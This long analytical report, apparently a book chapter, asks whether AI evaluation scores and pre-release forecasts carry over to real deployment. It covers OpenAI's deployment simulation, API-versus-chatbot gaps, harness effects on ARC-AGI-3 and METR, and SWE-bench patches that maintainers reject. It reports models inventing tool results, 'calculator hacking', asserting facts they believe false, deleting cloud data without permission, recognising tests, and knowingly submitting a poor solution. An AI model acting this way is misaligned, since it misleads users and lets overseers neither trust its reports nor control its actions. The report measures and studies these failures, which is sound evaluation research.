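Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*. For GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, it had five steps:

1. The researchers sampled user messages at random from past conversations with GPT-5.2. They kept each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discarded the rest.
2. GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply, in software meant to resemble ChatGPT.
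3. An automated audit searched the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. The researchers fixed a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies, and the share it flagged became the forecast, which the researchers then froze.
5. After the release, the same grader labelled a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compared the two rates.

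The part of the conversation that the new model receives is the *prefix*, $h$. If $X$ is the new model, $Y$ the old one and $c$ a kind of misbehaviour, the real rate and the forecast are

$$r(X) = \sum_h P^*(h)\,P^*(c \mid do(X), h) \quad\text{and}\quad r(X \to Y) = \sum_h P(h)\,P(c \mid do(X), h).$$

The two are equal if the same prefixes arrive in the same proportions after release, and if the new model answers a given prefix the same way in the simulation as in ChatGPT. The analyst doesn't have to choose task features or calculate weights, because requests common in ChatGPT are already common in the sample.

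### Four releases and twenty kinds of misbehaviour

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 200,000 come from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All used the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. Eleven of the 20 categories cover disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover deceptive or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. In one of these, *calculator hacking*, the model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search.

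The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts in March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

The revision did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the company's harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000 replies. The April forecast of 36.5 was further from the observed rate of 63.4.

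### Whether a rate will rise or fall

Challenging Prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content, so three changes of model give 27 cases in which both methods predict whether a rate will rise or fall. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, deployment simulation was right in 84% of the cases where the rate changed by that much.

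Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to those prompts, so the models tied, and a tie counts as a miss. Excluding extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The ties reveal a weakness in the prompts, since the real rate of extremist content changed each time. However, ten cases are too few to show how large the simulation's remaining advantage is.

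Before the release, a developer also can't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, only how large a change the simulation forecasts. Going by the published rates, the simulation forecast a change of at least that size in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in 10 of those, which is still a useful record. When the real change was smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9, so neither was much better than chance.

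### Forecasting the rates themselves

The following GPT-5.4 forecasts include some of the best and worst. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts the model has reasoned are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
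| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

False reports about tools rose threefold, almost exactly as the simulation forecast. The simulation also forecast a steep fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, so the forecast rate was about 21 times too low.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 and worst errors roughly ten times larger.

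The correlation between forecast and outcome makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4's rates across 20 categories ranged from 2 to 322 per 100,000. The published figures give a correlation of 0.88, but assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 in each category gives 0.87.

The registered tests compare the simulation's forecasts both with this assumption and with rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. To estimate those rates, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category, relating three earlier models' scores to their real rates. The tests score each forecast by how improbable it makes the observed counts, averaged over the categories. A low p-value favours the simulation.

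| Version of the analysis | p-value against the old rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April forecasts | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| April forecasts, baselines corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation did not do significantly better overall than the old rates in any of the three versions. The researchers had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts estimates and entered one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. Both mistakes favoured the simulation. Because they corrected these mistakes after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the final 0.047 as confirmation that the simulation beats Challenging Prompts.

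The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues conclude that the simulation is most useful when behaviour changes. That is reasonable, but part of the contrast results from how the categories are grouped, because the old rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group and by less in the second.

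Forecasts based on Challenging Prompts can be badly wrong when a developer has already fixed the failures it knows about. For help with non-violent crime, the rate of unsafe answers to these prompts fell from 7.7% with GPT-5.2 to zero with GPT-5.4, and the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

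### Changed conversations and a changed environment

A forecast can be wrong because GPT-5.4's users bring different conversations from GPT-5.2's, or because the simulation runs the model differently from ChatGPT. In a selection diagram, one selection node points to the features of the conversation and another to the harness. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment as well. Writing 5.4→5.2 for GPT-5.4 answering GPT-5.2's prefixes, we get

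$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{observed}} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} .$$

The first fraction compares two sets of prefixes in the same simulated environment, so it measures the error from the changed mix of conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to conversations from the same deployment, so it measures the error from the simulation. The forecast can be correct by luck if the two errors cancel, for example if the old prefixes halve the rate and the simulation doubles it.

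The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers think these errors arose mainly because the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since addressed. The "same system" assumption used for benchmark scores had failed, because the same model was running in a different harness.

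This is encouraging for the method, because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. The developer can also check the environment before a release by running the old model on that model's past conversations and comparing the result with the model's known rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check with GPT-5.5. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but it could not explain several of the errors for misaligned behaviour.

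For GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast changes by comparing simulations of the new and old models. If the environment distorts both rates by the same factor, the factor cancels. This method carries over the relative change between models instead of the rate itself, much as Huitfeldt recommends carrying over effects in medicine. For harassment, the simulated rate was 37.6 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. Applying that fall to GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 would have given a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the observed 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5.

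Applying the same adjustment to all nine categories with published figures lowers the median error from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.25, although it increases the error for some. The adjustment assumes that the environment affects both models alike. This is doubtful for a behaviour such as calculator hacking, because two models may respond very differently to the same unrealistic browser.

Frequent improvements had changed OpenAI's simulation so much by the time of GPT-5.6 that the company could not fairly compare its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 with how GPT-5.5 later behaved.

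### How fast users' prompts change

The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study end on 31 January 2026 and the GPT-5.4 measurements begin on 12 March, and people's use of ChatGPT may have changed in those six weeks. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates of misbehaviour and found that they typically varied more within one model's deployment than they changed from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model) during deployments, so changes in users' behaviour account for only part of the weekly variation. The researchers suggest taking prefixes from the most recent weeks.

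Evidence over a longer period comes from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* divides its English prompts from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 periods and compares them using MAUVE, a similarity score that approaches 1 for matching collections of text. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96 on average, while earlier prompts compared with later ones scored 0.54. Similarity fell as the time between periods grew. In a small sample that the researchers read themselves, later prompts tended to be longer and to give more explicit instructions about format.

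This drift reduced performance moderately. The researchers trained models on prompts up to one period, then tested them on prompts from a later period against models whose training data ran up to that later period. GPT-4o judged the answers, and the models with older data lost 44% of the comparisons and won 37%. The paper's headline loss rate of 73% also includes models trained on one group of users or one region and tested on another, which lost almost 90% of the time. A forecast based on last month's users may therefore be less reliable when a product reaches a new country than when the same people use it for another month.

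What users type also depends on the model they are using, but the simulation keeps the old model's replies in the earlier turns and generates only one new reply. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful gain from simulating several turns.

### Agents and simulated tools

A session in which an agent edits files and sends network requests is much harder to replay than a chat. The files and services the agent used may have changed, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the agent's tools. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent.

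The imitating model could consult the original session, so a new agent that issued the same command as the old one got the same result. It also had a database of past tool calls and their results, read-only access to network services, and a copy of the code from the time of the session, in which it could run commands. A separate judge model then saw the real and simulated versions of a session side by side and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge that could not tell the versions apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

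When GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real sessions. This is better evidence that the simulation is realistic than the judge's failure to spot it, because a judge can miss a difference that affects how an agent behaves.

A simulation of coding work inside OpenAI indicated that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without permission, are more common with GPT-5.6 than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. Some of the simulated sessions came from employees' use of a near-final GPT-5.6, so the test was easier than forecasting from the old model's traffic alone.

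### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 WildChat conversations. These date from 2023 and 2024, when users were talking to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The WildChat forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. They were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than chance but far from dependable.

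Auditors outside OpenAI also lack the models' private reasoning, which the graders use to detect deception. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. An auditor could use WildChat to find out roughly which problems are common, but it would be weak evidence that a new model is slightly safer than the old one. WildChat may also work less well for other companies' models, since its users were all talking to OpenAI's.

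### Whether the simulation looks like a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so simulated conversations should look no more like tests than real ones do. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify sessions as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and OpenAI reports a figure of 5.1% for simulated ones. For conventional evaluations, including coding and mathematics benchmarks, the figure was at least 98.9%. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" often revealed that these were tests.

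The researchers also looked for signs of test awareness in GPT-5.2's reasoning. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of sessions in two groups of conventional alignment tests. On all three of the researchers' measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate.

Results for a later model are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The last figure is not directly comparable because several models produced that traffic. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags in tasks where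 neither model showed such awareness, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain its better result, though unvoiced suspicion could still have contributed.

### Rare and new misbehaviour

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happened once in 10 million replies, a simulation of a million replies would have about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this with weights, but that works only if the old conversations include the kind that triggers the failure.

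The researchers also tested whether the audit would find new kinds of misbehaviour. It would have detected calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. This is only one success, obtained in hindsight and with a fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. Nobody has shown that the audit catches everything that appears at least ten times in the sample of 700,000, but if it does, GPT-5.4 very probably had no new kind of misbehaviour that occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies.

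### What the rates leave out

The published rates describe only part of ChatGPT's use. The study excludes business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes companies' use of the models through OpenAI's API. Applying the rates to GPT-5.4 in a bank's customer-service software would require a separate argument that the bank's conversations are similar enough to those in the study.

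Every rate also depends on the grader. The same model labels the simulated and the real replies, so the forecast can match the outcome even when both are wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that the grader for made-up facts has lower precision than others, and made-up facts were the most common category for GPT-5.4. Detecting deception depends on models continuing to reveal their intentions in their reasoning. The rates don't measure harm, because the grader has no information about whether anyone believed a false answer or followed dangerous advice. In the GPT-5.4 report, OpenAI also says that its estimates ignore safeguards outside the model, which may stop some unsafe replies from reaching users.

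All the evidence comes from one developer, which was replacing older models with newer ones in two existing products, ChatGPT and Codex. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work if a model could suddenly do much more. For example, if OpenAI had let ChatGPT make bank transfers for the first time with GPT-5.4, none of GPT-5.2's conversations would have contained a request to send money, and sampling more of them would not have helped.

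## The same questions through an API, a chatbot and different agent software

OpenAI's worst forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from running the right model in software that differed from ChatGPT's. Evaluators outside the company face the same problem because they usually test a model through its API, which lets a developer's program send requests to the model, while most people use it through a chatbot or a coding agent. Applying the test score to those products assumes that the evaluated system is the same as the deployed one, or $(m^*, h^*) = (m, h)$. Researchers can test this assumption by changing the system while keeping the tasks fixed.

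### Seven chatbots and their APIs

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, once through the API and once through the public chatbot. The questions came from nine benchmarks, six on general knowledge and reasoning and three on social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear).

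The researchers sent both versions of each question within seconds of each other, in case a provider updated its model in between. They asked each chatbot question in a new chat in a clean browser, with memory and personalisation off. They also turned off tools such as web search. They couldn't do this in Gemini's chatbot, so they told it not to search. They ran every question five times between March and May 2026 and graded all the answers by the same procedure. In the table, "agreement" is the chance that two runs of the same question are both right or both wrong.

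| System | Accuracy, API | Accuracy, chatbot | Agreement, API | Agreement, chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 90.6% | 88.7% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 90.4% | 86.1% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 87.3% | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88.9% | 84.3% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7% | 84.1% | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 85.7% | 83.3% | 95.0% | 91.2% |
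| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.8% | 76.1% | 96.7% | 95.7% |

All seven systems were less accurate and less consistent in the chatbot than through the API. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points lower (95% interval 1.2 to 5.6) and agreement was 2.1 points lower. GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse in ChatGPT than the older GPT-5.3 Instant did through the API.

The gap varies too much between benchmarks to correct a score by subtracting 3.4 points. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the API did better in 52, the chatbot did better in 7, and they tied in 4. GPT-5.3 Instant did significantly better in ChatGPT than through the API on two benchmarks, including the one for social bias.

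The largest gaps were on the sycophancy benchmark, which uses posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. It pairs each post with a version that reverses who was at fault, and a model fails if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 72.6% of the pairs through the API but on only 44.2% in the chatbot. The average gap across the other eight benchmarks is about 2.4 points. But a request for advice is closer to ordinary chatbot use than a multiple-choice question is, so the sycophancy result may matter more to users than that average does.

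The API rankings only partly carried over to the chatbots, with an average correlation of 0.52 across the nine benchmarks. The correlation was 0.96 for factual reliability, where API scores ranged from about 14% to 63%, and 0.11 for MMLU, a test of academic knowledge on which every system scored between about 92% and 96%. Systems with such close scores might also change places on a second run of the API test, so some of the reordering is probably noise. In the table's overall averages, only Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Fast swap places. Some reversals on individual benchmarks were larger. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led Haiku by 5.1 points through the API and trailed it by 0.7 in the chatbot.

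### Trying to reproduce the chatbot

If known settings caused the gap, an evaluator could copy them and keep using the API. Wang and colleagues tried this. Chatbots add a hidden system prompt to each conversation, and copies of several of these prompts have circulated publicly. Adding them to the API requests made the answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but reduced the average accuracy gap by only 0.1 points. Changing the randomness settings had no significant effect on accuracy. Changing how much the model could reason significantly affected accuracy only for GPT-5.4, and only on one of the two benchmarks tested.

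Providers don't disclose which build of a model answers in a chatbot, so the gap between API and chatbot scores may come from a different model, different software around it, or both. The distinction doesn't matter to a buyer who only wants to know whether the API score holds in ChatGPT, but an analyst who wants to correct the score needs to know the cause, which nobody outside the company has observed.

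The study also tested the chatbots without their usual tools, so the 3.4 points apply only to that setup. With web search on, ChatGPT might well beat the plain API on factual questions. The seven systems tested are no longer the newest.

### One model and twelve scores

Agents depend more on their harness than chatbots do, because they must track a long series of actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It scores agents on how many actions they need compared with people, not simply on the share of games they solve. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the test in two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The "Provider Adapter" uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to summarise a long history.

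ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The adapter also cost less at every level of reasoning effort. Changing the effort level shifted the score by as much as 45 points in the standard harness, but hardly at all with the adapter.

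OpenAI had found the reason about five weeks earlier with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced only a sixth as much output.

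GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, shows the same split. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it scored 100% in November 2026, but only with the adapter. In the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored almost 9 points higher in that harness, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of scores across models, GPT-6.2 leads by 100% to 97.72%.

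Comparing models across harnesses is even more misleading. The same table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, from the standard harness, and GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches the adapter result. The 92-point gap overstates the improvement over those two months. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain of 55 points.

OpenAI recommends testing with its own settings because they match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize defended the standard setup as the fair way to compare companies. The adapter score is the better starting point for a firm whose product keeps the model's reasoning, while the standard score is better for a firm whose older software throws it away. ARC Prize's policy is now to report the two results separately and label the harness.

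### METR's harnesses against commercial ones

A specialised harness doesn't always help. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR mostly uses two general-purpose harnesses. ReAct has the model act, look at the result and repeat. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before it carries one out. Readers had asked whether commercial coding agents would do much better.

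METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares different agent software on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 ran in ReAct and in Anthropic's Claude Code, and GPT-5 ran in Triframe and in OpenAI's Codex. METR recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of the results. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

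METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million because the lower limit could have held the commercial harnesses back, but the time horizon barely changed. The comparison covers only two models. A version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might have done better, although METR doubts that it would have doubled the time horizon.

The commercial products may have had no advantage because they are mostly for people who check in on the work, and METR's agents worked alone. In the logs, GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more if the user wanted, though there was none. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code completed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway. METR's result therefore supports using its time horizons for agents that work unsupervised in Claude Code or Codex, but it doesn't measure what a programmer and Claude Code achieve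 together.

The contrast with ARC-AGI-3 is probably because the standard ARC harness removed the model's memory of its own reasoning, which the games depend on. Nothing in METR's account suggests that ReAct or Triframe lacked anything as important for METR's software tasks.

### Bottlenecks that a score hides

Evaluators usually have to read an agent's logs to find out whether its harness lacks something. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* collects cases where logs changed the meaning of a score. In some benchmarks, tool-use errors account for half or more of the failures, and adding a missing tool often improves results by over 10%. Developers also train models to work with their own software, which can lower scores in open-source harnesses. METR saw no such drop, so evaluators have to check for it in each model.

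Other bottlenecks would remain when the agent is used in a product. Agents that browse the web get stuck on pop-ups and on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. A better model may get stuck in the same places, so that customers benefit little from its other improvements. Some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount, and these errors count the same in a pass rate as harmless failures.

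The paper's case study uses τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle requests from simulated airline customers. Because of errors and ambiguities in the tasks, the share of tasks that leading agents completed in all five attempts understated their ability by nearly 50%. Correcting the tasks would raise the score, but the logs also contained failures that would probably be catastrophic in deployment, so a score that understates ability can still overstate readiness for use.

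### Ordinary users and determined misusers

A product can raise a model's performance by adding search, files or a code interpreter. It can also lower performance through filters, stricter instructions or a smaller token budget. A buyer needs the result for one specific product, and that result may be higher or lower than the benchmark score.

A safety evaluator often has a different target. Someone trying to misuse a model can choose the harness, and can keep trying until something works. The quantity of interest is then

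$$\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}} E[Y \mid do(m,h)],$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of harnesses that the misuser could build or obtain. *Under-elicitation* means testing a model in a way that brings out less ability than it has. In these terms it is a change of system, because the tester runs $h$ and the misuser runs something better. If the tester's harness is in $\mathcal{H}$, its true success rate is a lower bound on the maximum. A high score is therefore evidence of danger, while a low one may only show that the tester's software was poor.

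The same model can score very differently with different agent software. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the makers of an agent toolkit got that score from Claude Opus 5, using a harness that keeps the history in an external log. ARC Prize's table lists the same model at 30.16%. The two runs may have used different games, but anyone who judged the model by the official score would have badly underestimated what it could do with outside software. Refusals can also lead to underestimates, because some evaluations count a refusal as a failure even though a misuser may find a way around it.

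Testers can look for signs that a better harness or a larger token budget would help. METR's extra tokens made little difference, which is some evidence that the budget wasn't the limit. For cyberattacks, the evidence suggests that more tokens do help. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites work by Folkerts and colleagues in which agents improved by a similar amount each time their token use grew by the same factor. Suppose an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks with 1 million tokens and 40% with 10 million. If the trend continues, an attacker who uses 100 million would succeed on 50%, although the tester never saw a rate above 40%.

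### What a record of the system must contain

"GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3" could mean any of twelve numbers between 17.5% and 99.9%. In the notation of the evaluation diagram, $E[Y \mid do(m)]$ has no definite value until someone specifies the harness $h$. A score published without its harness therefore has no defined source, and nobody can work out how the source differs from the target. To model the change, an analyst needs a record of:

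- the exact model build, and its reasoning and sampling settings
- the full text of the instructions, including any that the provider adds
- the available tools, and the errors they returned
- what the harness keeps, summarises and discards as the history grows
- the limits on tokens, time, money and number of attempts
- any routing between models, and any filtering of the output
- the scorer's rule and its decision on each answer

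The last item matters because scorers can mark correct work as wrong. METR had to rescore some runs after its scoring code rejected right answers that contained extra spaces or line breaks.

The analyst needs the same record for the deployed system. Chatbot providers keep much of this information private, including the model build and routing, so an outside evaluator can complete only part of the record.

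Even two complete records don't show how much a difference between them affects the score. Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness with no reasoning. Maximum reasoning effort alone raised that by 27.5 points, and switching to the adapter alone raised it by 61.5. Adding both gains gives an impossible 124.2%, while the actual score with both changes was 98.6%. Predicting the effect of several changes therefore requires tests that combine them.

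It is often easier to run some of the benchmark's tasks in the product and compare the results task by task, as Wang and colleagues did. A hundred tasks would often miss a gap of 3 points but would almost certainly reveal one as large as GPT-5.4's on WinoGrande, where it scored 94% through the API and 75% in ChatGPT.

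## Coding tests and what software maintainers accept

A company can run exactly the model and harness an evaluator tested and still overestimate the result if the benchmark's scorer accepts work that the company's programmers would reject. This violates the fourth of the seven assumptions, that the score tracks the outcome. Researchers can check this assumption for software because open-source projects have *maintainers*, who decide which changes to use. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a *pull request*, and a maintainer either merges it into the project or asks for revisions.

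### How SWE-bench Verified scores a change

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a reported issue that someone has since fixed. The model receives the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and must write a change that resolves the issue. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the two sets of tests that score the change. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The second set contains regression tests, which pass both before and after a correct fix and check whether the change broke other parts of the program. The model never sees the tests, and its change counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

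Some of the original tests rejected correct fixes, and some issue descriptions were too vague. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500. This set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard benchmark for developers to report when they released a model.

Tests check how a program behaves in the cases that the people who wrote them thought of, but not whether the code is readable or follows the project's conventions. In the evaluation diagram, passing the tests is the recorded score $V$. A maintainer's decision to merge is closer to the real outcome $Y$, although a merged change may still be of little use.

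### What maintainers did with changes that passed

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes for 95 issues, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The AI-written changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers were not told which changes came from people.

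Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, even though each had once been good enough to merge. METR treats the other 32% as noise in the review process and divides the AI acceptance rates by 0.68 to correct for it. Acceptance was on average 34.9 percentage points below the automated score before the correction and 24.2 points below after it (standard error 2.7).

The five models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56%. Subtracting 34.9 points leaves about 21% of attempts that maintainers would accept, or 37% of those that passed. Dividing 37% by 68% gives 55%, so even after this correction maintainers would reject about 45% of passing changes, which METR rounds to "roughly half".

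The correction is less certain than METR's error margins suggest, because those margins leave out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 human changes, the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 55% to 81%. The share of passing changes that maintainers would reject could therefore be from about a third to just over half. The correction also assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one.

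METR asked the reviewers to give the main reason for each rejection. Some changes passed the tests but contained bugs or didn't resolve the issue. Others resolved the issue but broke code elsewhere in the project. The rest had poor code quality, for example because they were too long or ignored the project's standards. Programmers can often fix poor code quality quickly, but METR got similar results when it counted every change that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

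The set-up favoured the models in that maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally ask a contributor to add. But the agents had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects that better prompting could remove many of the problems. The result applies most directly to an agent that works alone and submits once.

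An earlier METR study, from August 2025, suggested the same thing with far less data. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and the agent passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its changes and judged none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, so the result is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 60% for changes that pass. The agent had not written adequate tests for any of those four, a fault that maintainers in the later study were told to ignore.

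The August tasks were also larger, with human solutions changing more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed the tests, while the original programmers spent an average of 1.3 hours per task. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that a change nobody would merge as it stands can still save time.

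### Correct work that the tests reject

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing changes covering 27 issues, and they found a valid change for only one issue. A sample this small can't rule out a true share of up to about 19% of issues. If valid changes often fail the tests, the gap between score and acceptance is smaller than METR estimated.

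OpenAI's audit suggests that this happens on the harder tasks. The company chose 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. Some tests were too narrow, such as one that imports a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Other tests covered more than the task described. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also check two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time.

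The two findings are compatible because OpenAI deliberately looked where models failed, while METR's maintainers saw only a few failures. Together they show errors in both directions, so a score can be too high for one model and too low for another, depending on which errors affect each model's work.

### When one correction works for every model

A gap of 24 points would matter little if it were the same for every model, because a buyer could subtract it from any published score. A fixed ratio between acceptance and score would work equally well.

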